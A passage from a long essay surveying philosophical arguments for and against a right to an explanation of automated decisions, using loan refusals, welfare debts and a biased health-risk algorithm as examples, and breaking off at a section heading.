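Vredenburgh argues that knowing a system's general rules is nevertheless often enough. Her example is an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when they had no income and were entitled to benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see why their debt notices were wrong without an explanation of their own case. This worked because the mistake was in the general rule,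 and it would not have worked for a mistake in one person's file.

She also points to US discrimination law, which uses statistics to decide when an employer must justify itself. Under a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, there is evidence of discrimination if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 70%, and the employer has to defend its procedure. Employers then don't have to explain every rejection in advance. But somebody has to collect the figures, and a regulator has to be willing to act on them, which US credit regulators have become less willing to do.

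The free experts would work like caseworkers in a welfare office. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received refusal notices that gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason. They could no longer call a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. A caseworker who sees many refusals can also notice patterns that no single claimant would, which makes up for some of what a high-level explanation leaves out.

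For systems so complex that any simple account would be misleading, Vredenburgh's answer depends on the stakes. Low-stakes decisions do not trigger the right. If a high-stakes decision distributes harms or things to which people are entitled, the right prohibits opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to meet the rules. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, as long as all competitors are equally well informed, and the free expert could be an AI system. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reads this as support for post-hoc explanations that are somewhat inaccurate but good enough for self-advocacy. This reading is right about benefits but understates how much Vredenburgh would prohibit.

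The stakes of a decision are not always clear. Vredenburgh treats a single employer's decision as less serious than a single lender's, yet Behm failed to get any of the jobs he applied for. If many employers buy the same test, each rejection looks minor, but together they can keep someone out of work. Vredenburgh does allow for something similar in lending, where she says individual explanations matter less if the government makes banks use several different scoring models.

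### Trust and consent

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2022), base the right on informed consent. When people accept a company's terms of service, they agree to the use of their data as the terms describe it. But a company that applies machine learning to the data often cannot say in advance what it will infer or which purposes the data will serve, so the consent is incomplete at the time. Kim and Routledge argue that the company makes up for this by inviting people to trust it, as someone making a promise does, and that this trust is reasonable only if the company is ready to account for itself afterwards.

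They derive two rights from this. People whom a company has harmed or wronged have a right to a remedial explanation of what happened, who is responsible and what needs correcting. Everyone whose data the company uses has a right to an updating explanation, so that they can decide whether to keep trusting the company. They compare this to the case of a patient who agrees to have tissue removed and should later be able to refuse its use in research that nobody had foreseen.

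In their main example, Jamie Hansson applied for an Apple Card in 2019 and received a credit limit one-twentieth the size of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. New York's financial regulator later investigated the bank behind the card and found no unlawful discrimination. The remedial right could not stand alone because only people who have been wronged hold it, and Hansson could not find out whether she had been wronged without an explanation. Kim and Routledge likewise say that a remedial right without an updating right would exist only in name.

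They also show what a company could disclose. In a simple model, the score is a weighted sum:

y = β₀x₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is a fact about the applicant on a standardised scale, and each β is its learned weight. A generic explanation lists the facts with the largest weights, while a specific explanation lists those with the largest products βx for this applicant. Suppose income has a weight of 0.8 and length of credit history a weight of 0.3. An applicant with a slightly low income (−0.2) and a very short history (−2.5) loses 0.16 points for income and 0.75 for history. The generic explanation would put income first, although her short history lowered her score far more. Kim and Routledge acknowledge that a neural network's output does not divide so neatly into separate contributions, because the effect of each fact depends on all the others.

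The argument from consent covers only decisions that require consent, and Kim and Routledge accept that the right loses much of its basis where an organisation can justifiably act without consent. A court, for example, does not need a defendant's consent to sentence him. Vredenburgh's argument is therefore strongest where theirs is weakest, in cases where organisations have the most power over people. Kim and Routledge also doubt that explanations can "fundamentally solve" the problem of companies whose business depends on selling data and manipulating users. They still call the right a useful starting point, because people who know what a company does can at least stop trusting it.

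### Autonomy and legitimate authority

The philosopher Bram Vaassen bases the demand for explanations on autonomy. He argues that when opaque software makes life-changing decisions, people do not know which of their actions affect the outcome, so they cannot effectively shape their lives according to their own goals. This idea is close to Vredenburgh's notion of agency, but it does not depend on a theory of hierarchical institutions.

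In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham extend the idea of autonomy to cover people who can do nothing about a decision. They distinguish practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to govern one's own beliefs and attitudes. Even if Alice could never get a loan, an explanation would let her decide whether to blame herself, resent the lender or put the refusal down to bad luck. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) gives a similar example of someone who is refused health insurance because of an existing illness. She cannot change the reason for the refusal, but if she knows it, she can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system.

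Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a lender trying to respect Alice's autonomy would have difficulty choosing what to tell her. The lender does not know which facts about her life she could most easily change, so it has to guess what information would be useful to her. It could ask, but she would then have to reveal more about herself to an organisation that may already know too much. Showing her the whole model would avoid the guess but might overwhelm her. Barocas et al. accept that a well-chosen explanation may still increase her autonomy on balance, but think this may depend more on the lender's power than on the quality of the explanation. The objection has less force against appeals to cognitive agency, because Alice can make sense of a refusal without a plan for reversing it.

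Seth Lazar's main concern is political authority. As Taylor summarises his view, automated decision-making intensifies existing power relations, so the people who authorise that power must be able to determine whether those who hold it use it legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar thinks this publicity requirement cannot be met without explanations. The explanations need not be given to Alice personally, because it is the political community that must judge whether the power is legitimate.

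Lazar's reason for explaining systems to the public would therefore hold even if no individual read a refusal letter. It applies better to a welfare agency or a court than to a private lender, which voters did not appoint. A critic can also ask why the public needs an explanation of the model when people could judge an agency by its goals, legal powers and results. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, notes that he and others have proposed simpler kinds of transparency for this purpose.

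### Objections to the right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases no such right exists. They consider three versions of this right: a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that those in power must justify themselves in terms that citizens can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They conclude that the right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what its defenders want.

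Alice's case offers some support for each possibility. If an independent reviewer would find the errors in her file anyway, she doesn't need an explanation to get them corrected. If nobody can say how 500 data points combined, nobody can fulfil a duty to tell her. If the aim is to treat Black and white applicants equally, CFPB examiners can do more by comparing models than lenders can by sending explanation letters, however many they send.

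Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. How rare they are is an empirical question. Even if they are rare, a right can protect against something that seldom happens. Few people stand trial in a given year, but everyone has an interest in a fair trial if they are tried. Vredenburgh's first premise requires that the interest be widespread and the threat to it persistent, not that most decisions be wrong.

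They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions elsewhere in social and scientific policy. Vredenburgh can reply directly that her right applies to any hierarchical institution that people cannot avoid, whether or not it uses software. But this makes the right more burdensome, because the burden that has to be tolerable is now that of explaining decisions throughout public administration and much of the economy.

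Taylor doubts that anyone could supply the explanations people want. She assumes an explanation should at least identify a difference-maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way. It may be impossible to find one in a complex model. This seems too pessimistic about individual decisions, because a lender can change one entry in Alice's file, rerun the model and see whether the result changes, even if nobody understands how the model works. The harder task is to choose among the many changes that would have reversed the result.

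Taylor's other, more fundamental worry is that asking software for its reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. To judge whether that is fair, she needs to know the reason loan history counts. It might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or just of wealth. Taylor recommends that people judge automated systems by their outcomes instead, though she admits that it is unclear how well this would protect autonomy.

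Vredenburgh can reply that she is asking for the institution's reasons, not the software's. The institution has the duty to explain, and its staff can have reasons for what they chose to predict, which data they chose to collect and where they set the threshold. Taylor considers something like this reply and objects that companies usually keep their reasons secret. But a right to an explanation would end that secrecy, and Taylor says that it would make sense to ask a company for reasons if it became more open. The objection still holds where staff had no reason beyond the fact that a variable improved predictions. They would then have to say so, and an applicant could ask whether that is good enough.

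The newest objection is that requiring explanations can make decisions less accurate. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that explanations serve self-advocacy only if they are "thick", meaning that they track the truth and that someone else can check them. Giving such explanations is a problem for open-ended decisions, in which the criteria for a good choice have to be discovered rather than set in advance. Appointing the head of a research laboratory is probably an example. A panel that had to give reliable, checkable reasons would tend to rely on things that are easy to document, such as the number of papers published, and might pass over the best candidate. They argue that the same conflict between explanation and accuracy arises in AI systems. Because a duty to give thick explanations would make decisions worse, they conclude that the interest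 in self-advocacy cannot support a general right to an explanation. Where people are owed a thick explanation, the grounds are legality, fairness or trust.

This challenges Vredenburgh's compromise, in which a complex model is used to make decisions and a simple one to explain them. The compromise preserves accuracy, but only by giving people explanations that may be unreliable and impossible to check. If she insists on better explanations, the institution may have to use a simpler, less accurate model, and some of the people misjudged as a result could reasonably complain.

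She could reply that many of the decisions she cares about are not open-ended, because a legislature has defined who qualifies for a benefit or what counts as a crime. Lending is partly open-ended, since the lender knows that it wants repayment but has to discover what predicts it. She could also accept that a loss of accuracy is one consideration among others, and argue that people facing a serious harm could reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate procedure that they can understand and challenge. Her account already prohibits some opaque systems on that basis.

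It is uncertain how much accuracy an institution would lose under a right to an explanation. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear inverse relation between explainability and accuracy, and notes that a more accurate model does not always lead to better decisions when a person has the final say. In one experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate system. The result does not show that explanations would have helped them, but it shows that a model's accuracy is a poor measure of how much a right to an explanation would worsen decisions.

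### The charge of a double standard

People are not very transparent either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) review evidence that much human decision-making is also opaque. They worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how well people can explain their own decisions. A loan officer who refuses Alice a loan may sincerely cite her debts when he was influenced by her accent. If society accepts his explanation, it seems inconsistent to demand a complete causal account from a computer.

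Taylor similarly complains that a right to an explanation would require far more scrutiny of institutions than society ever applied to bank managers or actuaries. This is partly wrong for lending, since US lenders already have to give reasons for refusals, whether a person or an algorithm decides.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that in some situations algorithms should be more transparent than people. One might agree because a single model can judge millions of applicants, so one hidden fault affects far more people than the prejudice of one loan officer, and nobody can escape it by going to another branch. Giving reasons also affects how people behave. An officer who tells one applicant that his debts were too high is under some pressure to treat the next applicant with similar debts the same way, whereas a post-hoc explanation does not constrain the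 model's later decisions. Vredenburgh adds that explanations may take fewer resources to produce for algorithms than for people, and says the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people.

Zerilli and colleagues have a strong case against anyone who demands a complete causal account from machines but accepts a few plausible words from people. But people's failure to explain themselves well does not show that poor explanations are acceptable from either. Vredenburgh's right largely avoids the charge of a double standard, because it requires an institution to give the rules it applied and its reasons for them, whether a person or a machine made the decision. If a loan officer refuses an applicant on a hunch, that applicant has as good a claim to an explanation as Alice.

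### What remains of the right

The version of the right that best survives these objections is narrower than a right to know how a model works, and it covers only high-stakes decisions by institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. The institution must state its rules and the reasons for them accurately enough that people can follow or challenge them, and provide expert help to those who need it. If serious harms or entitlements are at stake and nobody can give such an account, the institution may not use the system to make the decision. Alice's case suggests that Vredenburgh's list should also include access to the data and log behind an individual decision, because knowing the general rules will not reveal a mistake in one person's file.

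An institution might be able to meet these demands while still using an opaque model. Buijsman argues that people need an explanation of the final decision, and that someone can give one without referring to the AI if the system only supported their own reasoning. For instance, a model might flag unusual entries in Alice's file for a loan officer to check and weigh himself. Buijsman would avoid high-risk uses in which software effectively makes the decision and a person only checks the output. Most automated lending works roughly that way, or without any person, so his proposal would require large changes.

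None of these defenders holds the sufficiency claim. Lazar, on Taylor's account, treats explanation as necessary for legitimate power. Vredenburgh calls the right one part of a package. People who learn why an agency stopped their benefits still need an appeals process to overturn the decision, and an appeals process is little use to people who do not know whether to appeal. She adds that explanations are no "silver bullet", and that where there are too few routes to a good job, it may be better to create more of them than to advise people on how to compete. Rubel and colleagues come closest to making information a remedy in itself, because they argue that someone who understands why a lender refused her can again make sense of her situation. But this remedies only one of the wrongs that opacity causes, and she would still not have the loan.

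## Philosophical arguments that disclosure is the wrong remedy

When a lender refuses Alice a loan, she may want to know why, but she probably cares more about whether the refusal was right. Several philosophers think the debate over explanations has neglected this question. Some say a lender may use a system nobody can explain, provided it has tested the system well. Others think the lender should show that its decision was correct or give her case proper consideration, and they doubt that explaining the software does either. Some also argue that disclosure can itself do harm.

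### Reliability without explanation

The case for doing without explanations is strongest in medicine, where doctors have long used treatments that work for unknown reasons. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give the example of paracetamol, which has relieved pain for decades although researchers still don't fully know how it works. Patients trust it because of clinical trials and the agencies that license drugs.

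Alex John London argued in 2019 that when nobody understands the underlying causes of a disease, it is wrong for hospitals to prefer an explainable diagnostic system to a more accurate one. Suppose an opaque system finds 95 of every 100 tumours and an explainable one finds 90. A hospital that chose the explainable system would miss five more tumours in every 100, and the patients affected would have a serious complaint against it.

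Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma generalise this into a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, whether or not anyone can explain it. Buijsman points out that reliability in this sense requires more than a high test score. Developers must also have specified, built and maintained the system in ways that experts recognise as sound, and its output must be a sensible guide to the decision. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this standard even if it tested well, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality.

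Maya Krishnan applies similar reasoning to discrimination. To find out whether a lender treats groups differently, an investigator needs to know who got loans and who didn't, but not how the model works. She adds that developers already have techniques for reducing bias that don't require an explainable model. The CFPB's work on credit card lenders partly supports her. Its examiners found racial disparities through statistical analysis, but they also had access to the models.

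Reliability is harder to establish in lending than in medicine. A hospital usually finds out whether a patient had a tumour, but a lender that refuses Alice never finds out whether she would have repaid, so it cannot directly measure how many of its refusals are mistakes. Reliability also describes the process as a whole rather than any single decision. If a model is right about 95% of applicants, Alice still wants to know whether she is one of the other 5%.

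### What accuracy leaves out

Buijsman's main objection accepts that outcomes are what matter. As his recruiter example showed, people can do worse with a more accurate system. They can also ignore a system that is better than they are.

Organisations also have to correct their mistakes. Some are errors of fact, which Alice could spot if she saw her data. In other cases she might accept every fact but reject the reasoning, and to do that she would have to know what it was. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer propose that people instead suggest a different decision rule, which the organisation then tests against its own. Buijsman replies that with an opaque system nobody is sure what the existing rule is. Alice could easily find another model that would have approved her, but this would not show that the other model was better.

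Engineers need explanations too, to stop mistakes from recurring. Tesla's driving software once took the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. Anyone could guess the cause from the colour and shape, but most faults are subtler. Buijsman admits this may be partly wishful thinking, because engineers who know why a neural network failed still have few ways to fix it apart from retraining. He also accepts that people who care only about outcomes have no reason to reject an opaque system that still leads to better results. His objection to the reliabilists is therefore a prediction about what will work, and experiments could prove it wrong.

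He thinks the final decision must be explainable even if the AI is not, so he looks for arrangements that keep the AI separate from the decision. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of determining whether the patient has the condition. The doctor can then explain the diagnosis from the test results alone. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and a patient went for further tests if either flagged something suspicious. At one health insurer, software pays the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to an employee, who assesses them without its help.

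A lender could copy the insurer by having its model approve the safest applicants automatically and leaving the rest to a loan officer who never saw the score. If Alice were refused, she would then get a real reason, because a person would have made the decision. The arrangement would still hide some unfairness. If the model gave lower scores to one group, members of that group would more often face a slower and stricter review, even if every loan officer was fair.

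### Justification instead of explanation

Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu agree that people need more than accuracy figures, but they think people need a justification. On their view, a decision is correct if it meets the standards that matter for decisions of that kind, and its "correct-making features" are the facts that make it so. For example, a medical treatment may be correct because it fits the patient's priorities. Models usually use proxies, measurable things that tend to go along with these features, so an explanation of the model tells people about the proxies.

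They illustrate this with Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years but would also take away his appetite and blister his mouth. Dave comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy eating. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity, while his doctor, Susan, favours chemotherapy. If Susan learns only that ethnicity influenced the recommendation, she may reject it as biased, and Dave will get the wrong treatment. She needs to hear that chemotherapy would take away something he values more than extra time.

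Babic and colleagues, including Savulescu, therefore imagine a "Justifiable AI" with two parts. An opaque model makes the recommendation, and a second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, writes an argument that the recommendation is correct. The argument need not match how the first model reached its answer. They compare this to an appeal court, which checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to discover the judge's true motives.

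The example of Dave also gives some support to disclosure. The system has information only about his background, and many people with that background would choose chemotherapy. The argument it writes is useful only if it prompts Susan to ask Dave what he wants. If she knows that the recommendation rests on his ethnicity, she has a good reason to ask.

A more general objection is that the second model will write an argument for whatever the first one recommends. Many people cannot tell a good argument from one that only sounds good, so a persuasive justification could lead them to accept a mistake. Similarly, Pasquale (2025) worries in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* that government agencies can now use generative AI to produce reasons for decisions that no official has thought through.

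Muralidharan and Savulescu accept the risk but reply that a wrong decision is harder to defend, so the argument for it is more likely to contain an invented fact or a faulty step. They also think people are better at finding errors in someone else's argument than at constructing a sound one. And they want a justifiable system to be reliable too, which would leave it with fewer bad decisions to defend.

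How much weight an argument deserves depends on that reliability. They compare system A, which is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, with system B, which is right 80% of the time and gives reasons. They say that B's reasons can sometimes justify siding with B. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the systems make mistakes independently. The probability that A is right and B is wrong is then 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198, and the probability of the reverse is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. So when the systems disagree, A is about 25 times as likely to be right. We should side with B only if an argument as good as B's is more than about 25 times as likely to appear when B is right as when B is wrong. A test result that Susan can check might meet that standard. Fluent prose does not, because a language model can write it in support of either answer.

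### Good reasons that hide a bias

Muralidharan and Savulescu discuss a harder case for their view. Sam, who is Black, has a credit score of 680, and a bank turns him down. The bank's justification is that his score is below 720, which is a reasonable standard. But the underlying model turns down similar white applicants only if they score below about 660, which would also be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. Each rejection letter looks fair, and the bias shows only when someone compares the letters.

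They answer that explaining the model would not solve this either. Even a simple, readable model may use race or a proxy for it, because past injustice has affected people's savings and incomes, and therefore their ability to repay. They don't think this alone makes a lending procedure unfair, although they accept that its results may be unfair. Instead, a regular audit reveals the bias against Sam by checking whether the bank's justifications are consistent with each other.

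This argument is convincing about Sam, who could not discover the bias from his own letter, whatever it contained, but less convincing as a case against explaining models. An auditor would see the bias at once in a readable model with a cut-off of 720 for one group and 660 for another.

They also argue that only the human decision-maker's procedure has to be fair. In another example, a banker refuses anyone with a score under 700, on the advice of software that secretly uses 710 for Indian applicants. By chance, no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710. They call the banker's procedure fair, and say that if such an applicant did appear, the banker would notice that the advice did not fit the stated standard. This assumes that the banker is attentive. They also limit their argument to systems that advise a person, whereas Alice's lender used a rule that turned a single model's output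 into a refusal without a person deciding.

### The health algorithm that predicted costs

Muralidharan and Savulescu's best evidence comes from a real case. Many US hospitals and insurers use software to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of one widely used product. They used a large hospital's records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, including the software's risk score for each. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the extra-help programme automatically, and the rest of the top 45% were referred to their doctors for consideration.

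The researchers compared the scores with the patients' health. Among patients at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

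The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. The bias arose because it predicted costs rather than health. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced one measure of the bias by 84%.

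Muralidharan and Savulescu point out that knowing exactly how the software calculated expected costs would not have shown whether costs were the right thing to use. That depends on what the programme should aim to do, which no fact about the model can settle. If the programme should help the patients in greatest need, using the software wronged Black patients. If it should help those who would benefit most, and costs happened to track benefit, the same scores might be defensible.

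The case supports Krishnan's position, since the researchers found the bias in the results without examining the model's inner workings. It raises a problem for London's, because a system can accurately predict the wrong thing. Durán and Jongsma could argue that the software was never reliable in their sense, because cost is a poor guide to need. But somebody had to check whether it was a good guide, and the hospitals had used the scores without doing so.

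Disclosure was useful here to researchers rather than patients. A patient who learned that her score was low because her medical bills were low might have been pleased. The researchers could trace the bias to its source because they knew what the software predicted and could compare its scores with health records. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) counts the exposure of bias among the main benefits of disclosing decision-makers' proxies, along with accountability, better decisions and the chance to challenge errors. People who know which proxy a system uses can check whether it is a bad one.

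### Owing people consideration

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that the wrong lies in how the decision-maker treats the person's case. In their view, decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, and using an opaque system sometimes violates those duties. They consider this a strong reason against opaque systems, but not grounds for banning them all.

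Some of these duties are evidential, meaning they concern how the decision-maker forms a view of the facts. Under this heading, Grant and colleagues discuss accuracy, ignoring available evidence, and evidence that it is morally wrong to use. Alice's lender seems to have failed on all three. It filled gaps in her file with guesses from her neighbours' data, deleted the record of her newspaper reading, and marked her down for not voting, though many people would say that whether she votes is none of a lender's business.

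The practical duties concern what the decision-maker then does, and some of them apply to decision rules. The lender's rule of refusing a loan after one bad verdict out of five gives great weight to the risk of losing money and very little to Alice's interest in getting one. Grant and colleagues also describe duties of "agential consideration", which go beyond having a good rule. A natural reading is that someone must consider the applicant's interests, which a rule cannot do even if it serves her well.

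Telling Alice about these failures afterwards would not correct them. If the lender tells her that it ignored her newspaper visits, it has still ignored them, and admitting that it used her voting record does not make that use fair. Telling her earlier could help, because if the lender showed her the file before deciding and asked for corrections, she could supply the missing evidence for the lender to consider.

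Disclosure alone does not give an automated system a way to take in what an applicant says. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes a student with no credit history who applies for a loan. She can tell a human adviser that she is a student and may get a better offer. Software that does not collect this information cannot use it, even if she has read everything the lender publishes.

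The most useful disclosure may be to the decision-maker. Suppose a loan officer sees Alice's debts and a score that puts her risk of default at 12%. If he does not know whether the score already reflects the debts, he may weigh the evidence wrongly, by counting them twice or not at all. Explaining to him what the score includes could prevent this, even if Alice never saw the explanation.

An informed applicant might also agree to have software decide her case, and so give up her claim to fuller consideration. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that organisations often impose these systems, so even people who understood them well enough to consent might have no real choice. A single provider may control a service that someone needs, and it is unreasonable to expect people to go without some services.

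A reliabilist could object that a model using 500 facts considers Alice more fully than a tired loan officer who looks at six. This is a fair objection about the evidential duties, which include accuracy. It is weaker against the practical duties, because using more facts about Alice does not mean giving her interests more weight. Human decision-makers can also breach these duties, so the view does not depend on the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues criticise.

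### Trusting software as people trust experts

People rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) suggests that this practice could show when it is right to use opaque AI. A patient trusts a surgeon without understanding the evidence for an operation because medical schools and licensing boards have checked the surgeon's competence. Ross argues that people value transparency in AI mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy. If they can establish trustworthiness in another way, they may not need transparency.

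Ross adapts conditions that the philosopher John Hardwig proposed in 1985 for deferring to an expert. Under the adapted conditions, an opaque model may be acceptable for an important task if neither people nor transparent models have done the task at the scale needed, transparent models cannot practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available. The benefits of success must also outweigh the harms of failing and of not attempting the task.

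Forecasting extreme weather or protecting the world's food supply might meet these conditions. Consumer lending probably does not, since lenders have used simple scoring formulas for decades. Ross accepts that many existing uses of opaque AI would not meet them, so the argument is closer to its opponents' position than it first appears.

The harder problem is certifying a model. Licensing boards have earned trust over a long time, while AI has a short and uneven record, as Ross admits. One of Ross's suggestions is to measure a model's experience in epochs, the number of times it has gone through its training data. This is a poor substitute for a track record, because a model can go through the same data a thousand times and just memorise it.

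Ross also suggests checking whether several independent models agree. Alice's lender had five models, and four of them classed her as a reliable payer. Ross thinks a layperson should follow the majority when experts disagree, and a lender that did the same with its models would have approved her. But Ross wants the models to have different designs and training data. The lender's five learned from the same 100,000 people and used the same guesses about Alice, so they could easily have made the same mistake.

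Some philosophers deny that software can be trusted at all. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, discusses Inkeri Koskinen's claim that AI applications used in science are not appropriate objects of trust, so scientists who rely on opaque ones cannot have well-founded trust in the results. Peters denies that such trust requires full transparency. Ross could answer that people trust the institutions that certify a system, as they do with medicines. Those institutions would then have to examine the system thoroughly, so its developer would have to disclose a great deal to them.

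### Harm from disclosure itself

Hao Wang has argued that transparency about algorithms can be a form of manipulation. His example is the FICO score, a measure of creditworthiness that more than 90% of US lenders use. FICO discloses which kinds of data affect the score, such as whether people pay their bills on time. According to Wang, consumers come to see the scoring standards as natural and necessary. They discipline themselves to meet them and stop asking whether the system is fair, which benefits lenders by giving them more dependable borrowers. Wang calls this manipulation because it exploits people's vulnerabilities.

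Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*, thinks Wang is right to be suspicious of disclosure, but for the wrong reason. Following norms is an ordinary human trait, so it is unclear what vulnerability the company exploits. If the scoring system is unfair, it was already unfair before it was disclosed, and Klenk doubts that people would be better off knowing nothing about it.

Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is influence that aims to have some effect but is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. On this view, a company that describes its algorithm in a video because people learn well from videos is not manipulating them. If it chose the video to impress the public, it would be manipulating people, even if the video contained the same facts and the company intended no harm.

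On this account, many refusal letters may be manipulative, because a lender that copies standard wording to satisfy a regulator is not trying to help Alice think. Klenk suggests that the wish to reveal reasons need not be the main motive, as long as it has a real influence on the choice. But Alice cannot observe the lender's motives, and a clear letter is just as useful to her if the lender wrote it grudgingly. The argument is therefore more relevant to how to judge the lender than to whether to make it disclose. A regulator could avoid the question of motive by requiring a format that has helped applicants in tests.

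In *Transparency is Surveillance*, C. Thi Nguyen is concerned with how transparency affects the people who have to give reasons. He builds on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that demands for transparency encourage people to hide their actual reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen thinks the damage can go further, because experts often have reasons that only other experts can appreciate. If they must justify everything to the public, they may stop doing what they cannot justify in public terms, which would make their decisions worse. He makes a similar argument about communities, whose members may share an understanding that is hard to convey to outsiders.

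A caseworker might sense from long experience that a family is in trouble even though its paperwork is in order. If she has to defend every decision to an auditor, she may learn to act only on the paperwork. Cordasco and Véliz raise much the same worry about a duty to give checkable reasons. The pressure can also affect software designers. A lender that must publish the variables its software uses may drop one that predicts repayment well but would seem silly in a news report.

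Requiring people to give public reasons for their decisions is sometimes good. A loan officer's instinct may be prejudice, and the requirement makes it harder to act on. Nguyen accepts this, and says that transparency exposes corruption and bias by the same means that it restricts skilled judgment. He offers no formula for balancing the two and expects only painful compromises. Philosophical argument cannot measure either effect, and their sizes probably differ a good deal between a child protection office and a bank.

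### What these positions concede to disclosure

Each of these positions requires someone outside the lender to have some information. If reliability is what justifies a system, regulators or independent testers have to see the test results, because otherwise the public has to trust the lender's account of them. Muralidharan and Savulescu want access to a model's training data and validation procedures, as well as audits of its justifications. Under their proposal, Alice would also get more information about her case than most lenders give now, since a justification is itself information.

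One of Babic and colleagues' examples supports disclosure more than they seem to intend. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm does not always produce trust. But a patient who had this rule explained to him would be right to lose trust, because he would have learned that the allocation was unjust. This is hard to reconcile with Muralidharan and Savulescu's claim that how a system reached its output has no bearing on whether a decision meets the proper standards. The claim is more plausible when a person weighs the system's advice and decides on other grounds. When the software's rule determines the decision, as it did for Alice, finding out whether she was treated fairly involves finding out the rule.

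Buijsman accepts that people can object to the use of a system as a whole without an explanation of how it works, if the organisation publishes performance figures and shows whether human oversight and appeals correct the system's mistakes. To challenge a single decision, they would still need the reasoning behind it.

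## Formal models of what explanations prove and how disclosure changes behaviour

An applicant who is given the full reasoning behind a loan refusal may still be unable to get it overturned, because they also have to show that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, analyse mathematically what the common kinds of explanation can prove. They find that even a true explanation, combined with sound common sense, shows only that the model is wrong about someone similar to the applicant. They treat the lender's system as fixed. Other formal models describe how lenders, applicants and shoppers change their behaviour when they know what others can see.

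### Three senses of a correct decision

In an invented example, Alice applies to another lender, which earns $400 if a borrower repays and loses $600 if the borrower defaults. Lending to her is profitable on average only if her probability of repaying is above 60%. The lender's model gives her a score of 0.58, so the lender refuses her.

Freiesleben and colleagues define three decisions, each of which equals 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

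- The *normatively correct* decision is d*(i) = y(i), where y(i) is 1 if person i would in fact repay and 0 if not.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p(x) is the true probability that someone with features x repays, and τ is the lender's threshold, 0.60 in this case.
- The *actual* decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p̂ is the lender's model, which only estimates p, and x̃ is the data in the lender's file, which may contain mistakes.

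Alice's refusal is normatively wrong if she would have repaid, and epistemically wrong if people with her true features repay more than 60% of the time. A decision can be wrong in one sense and right in the other. If 100 applicants each have a 55% chance of repaying, the lender is epistemically right to refuse them all, but about 55 of them would have repaid.

In this framework, "normatively correct" means consistent with the lender's own choice of what to predict and how much risk to accept, not morally right. This standard is useful because applicants and lenders settle most disputes without a court, and Alice doesn't have to win an argument about ethics if she can show that the lender broke its own standard. But it doesn't cover her objection that her voting record is none of the lender's business, or complaints about a model that predicts accurately because past discrimination has made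 some groups poorer.

### Why explanations reveal only a nearby error

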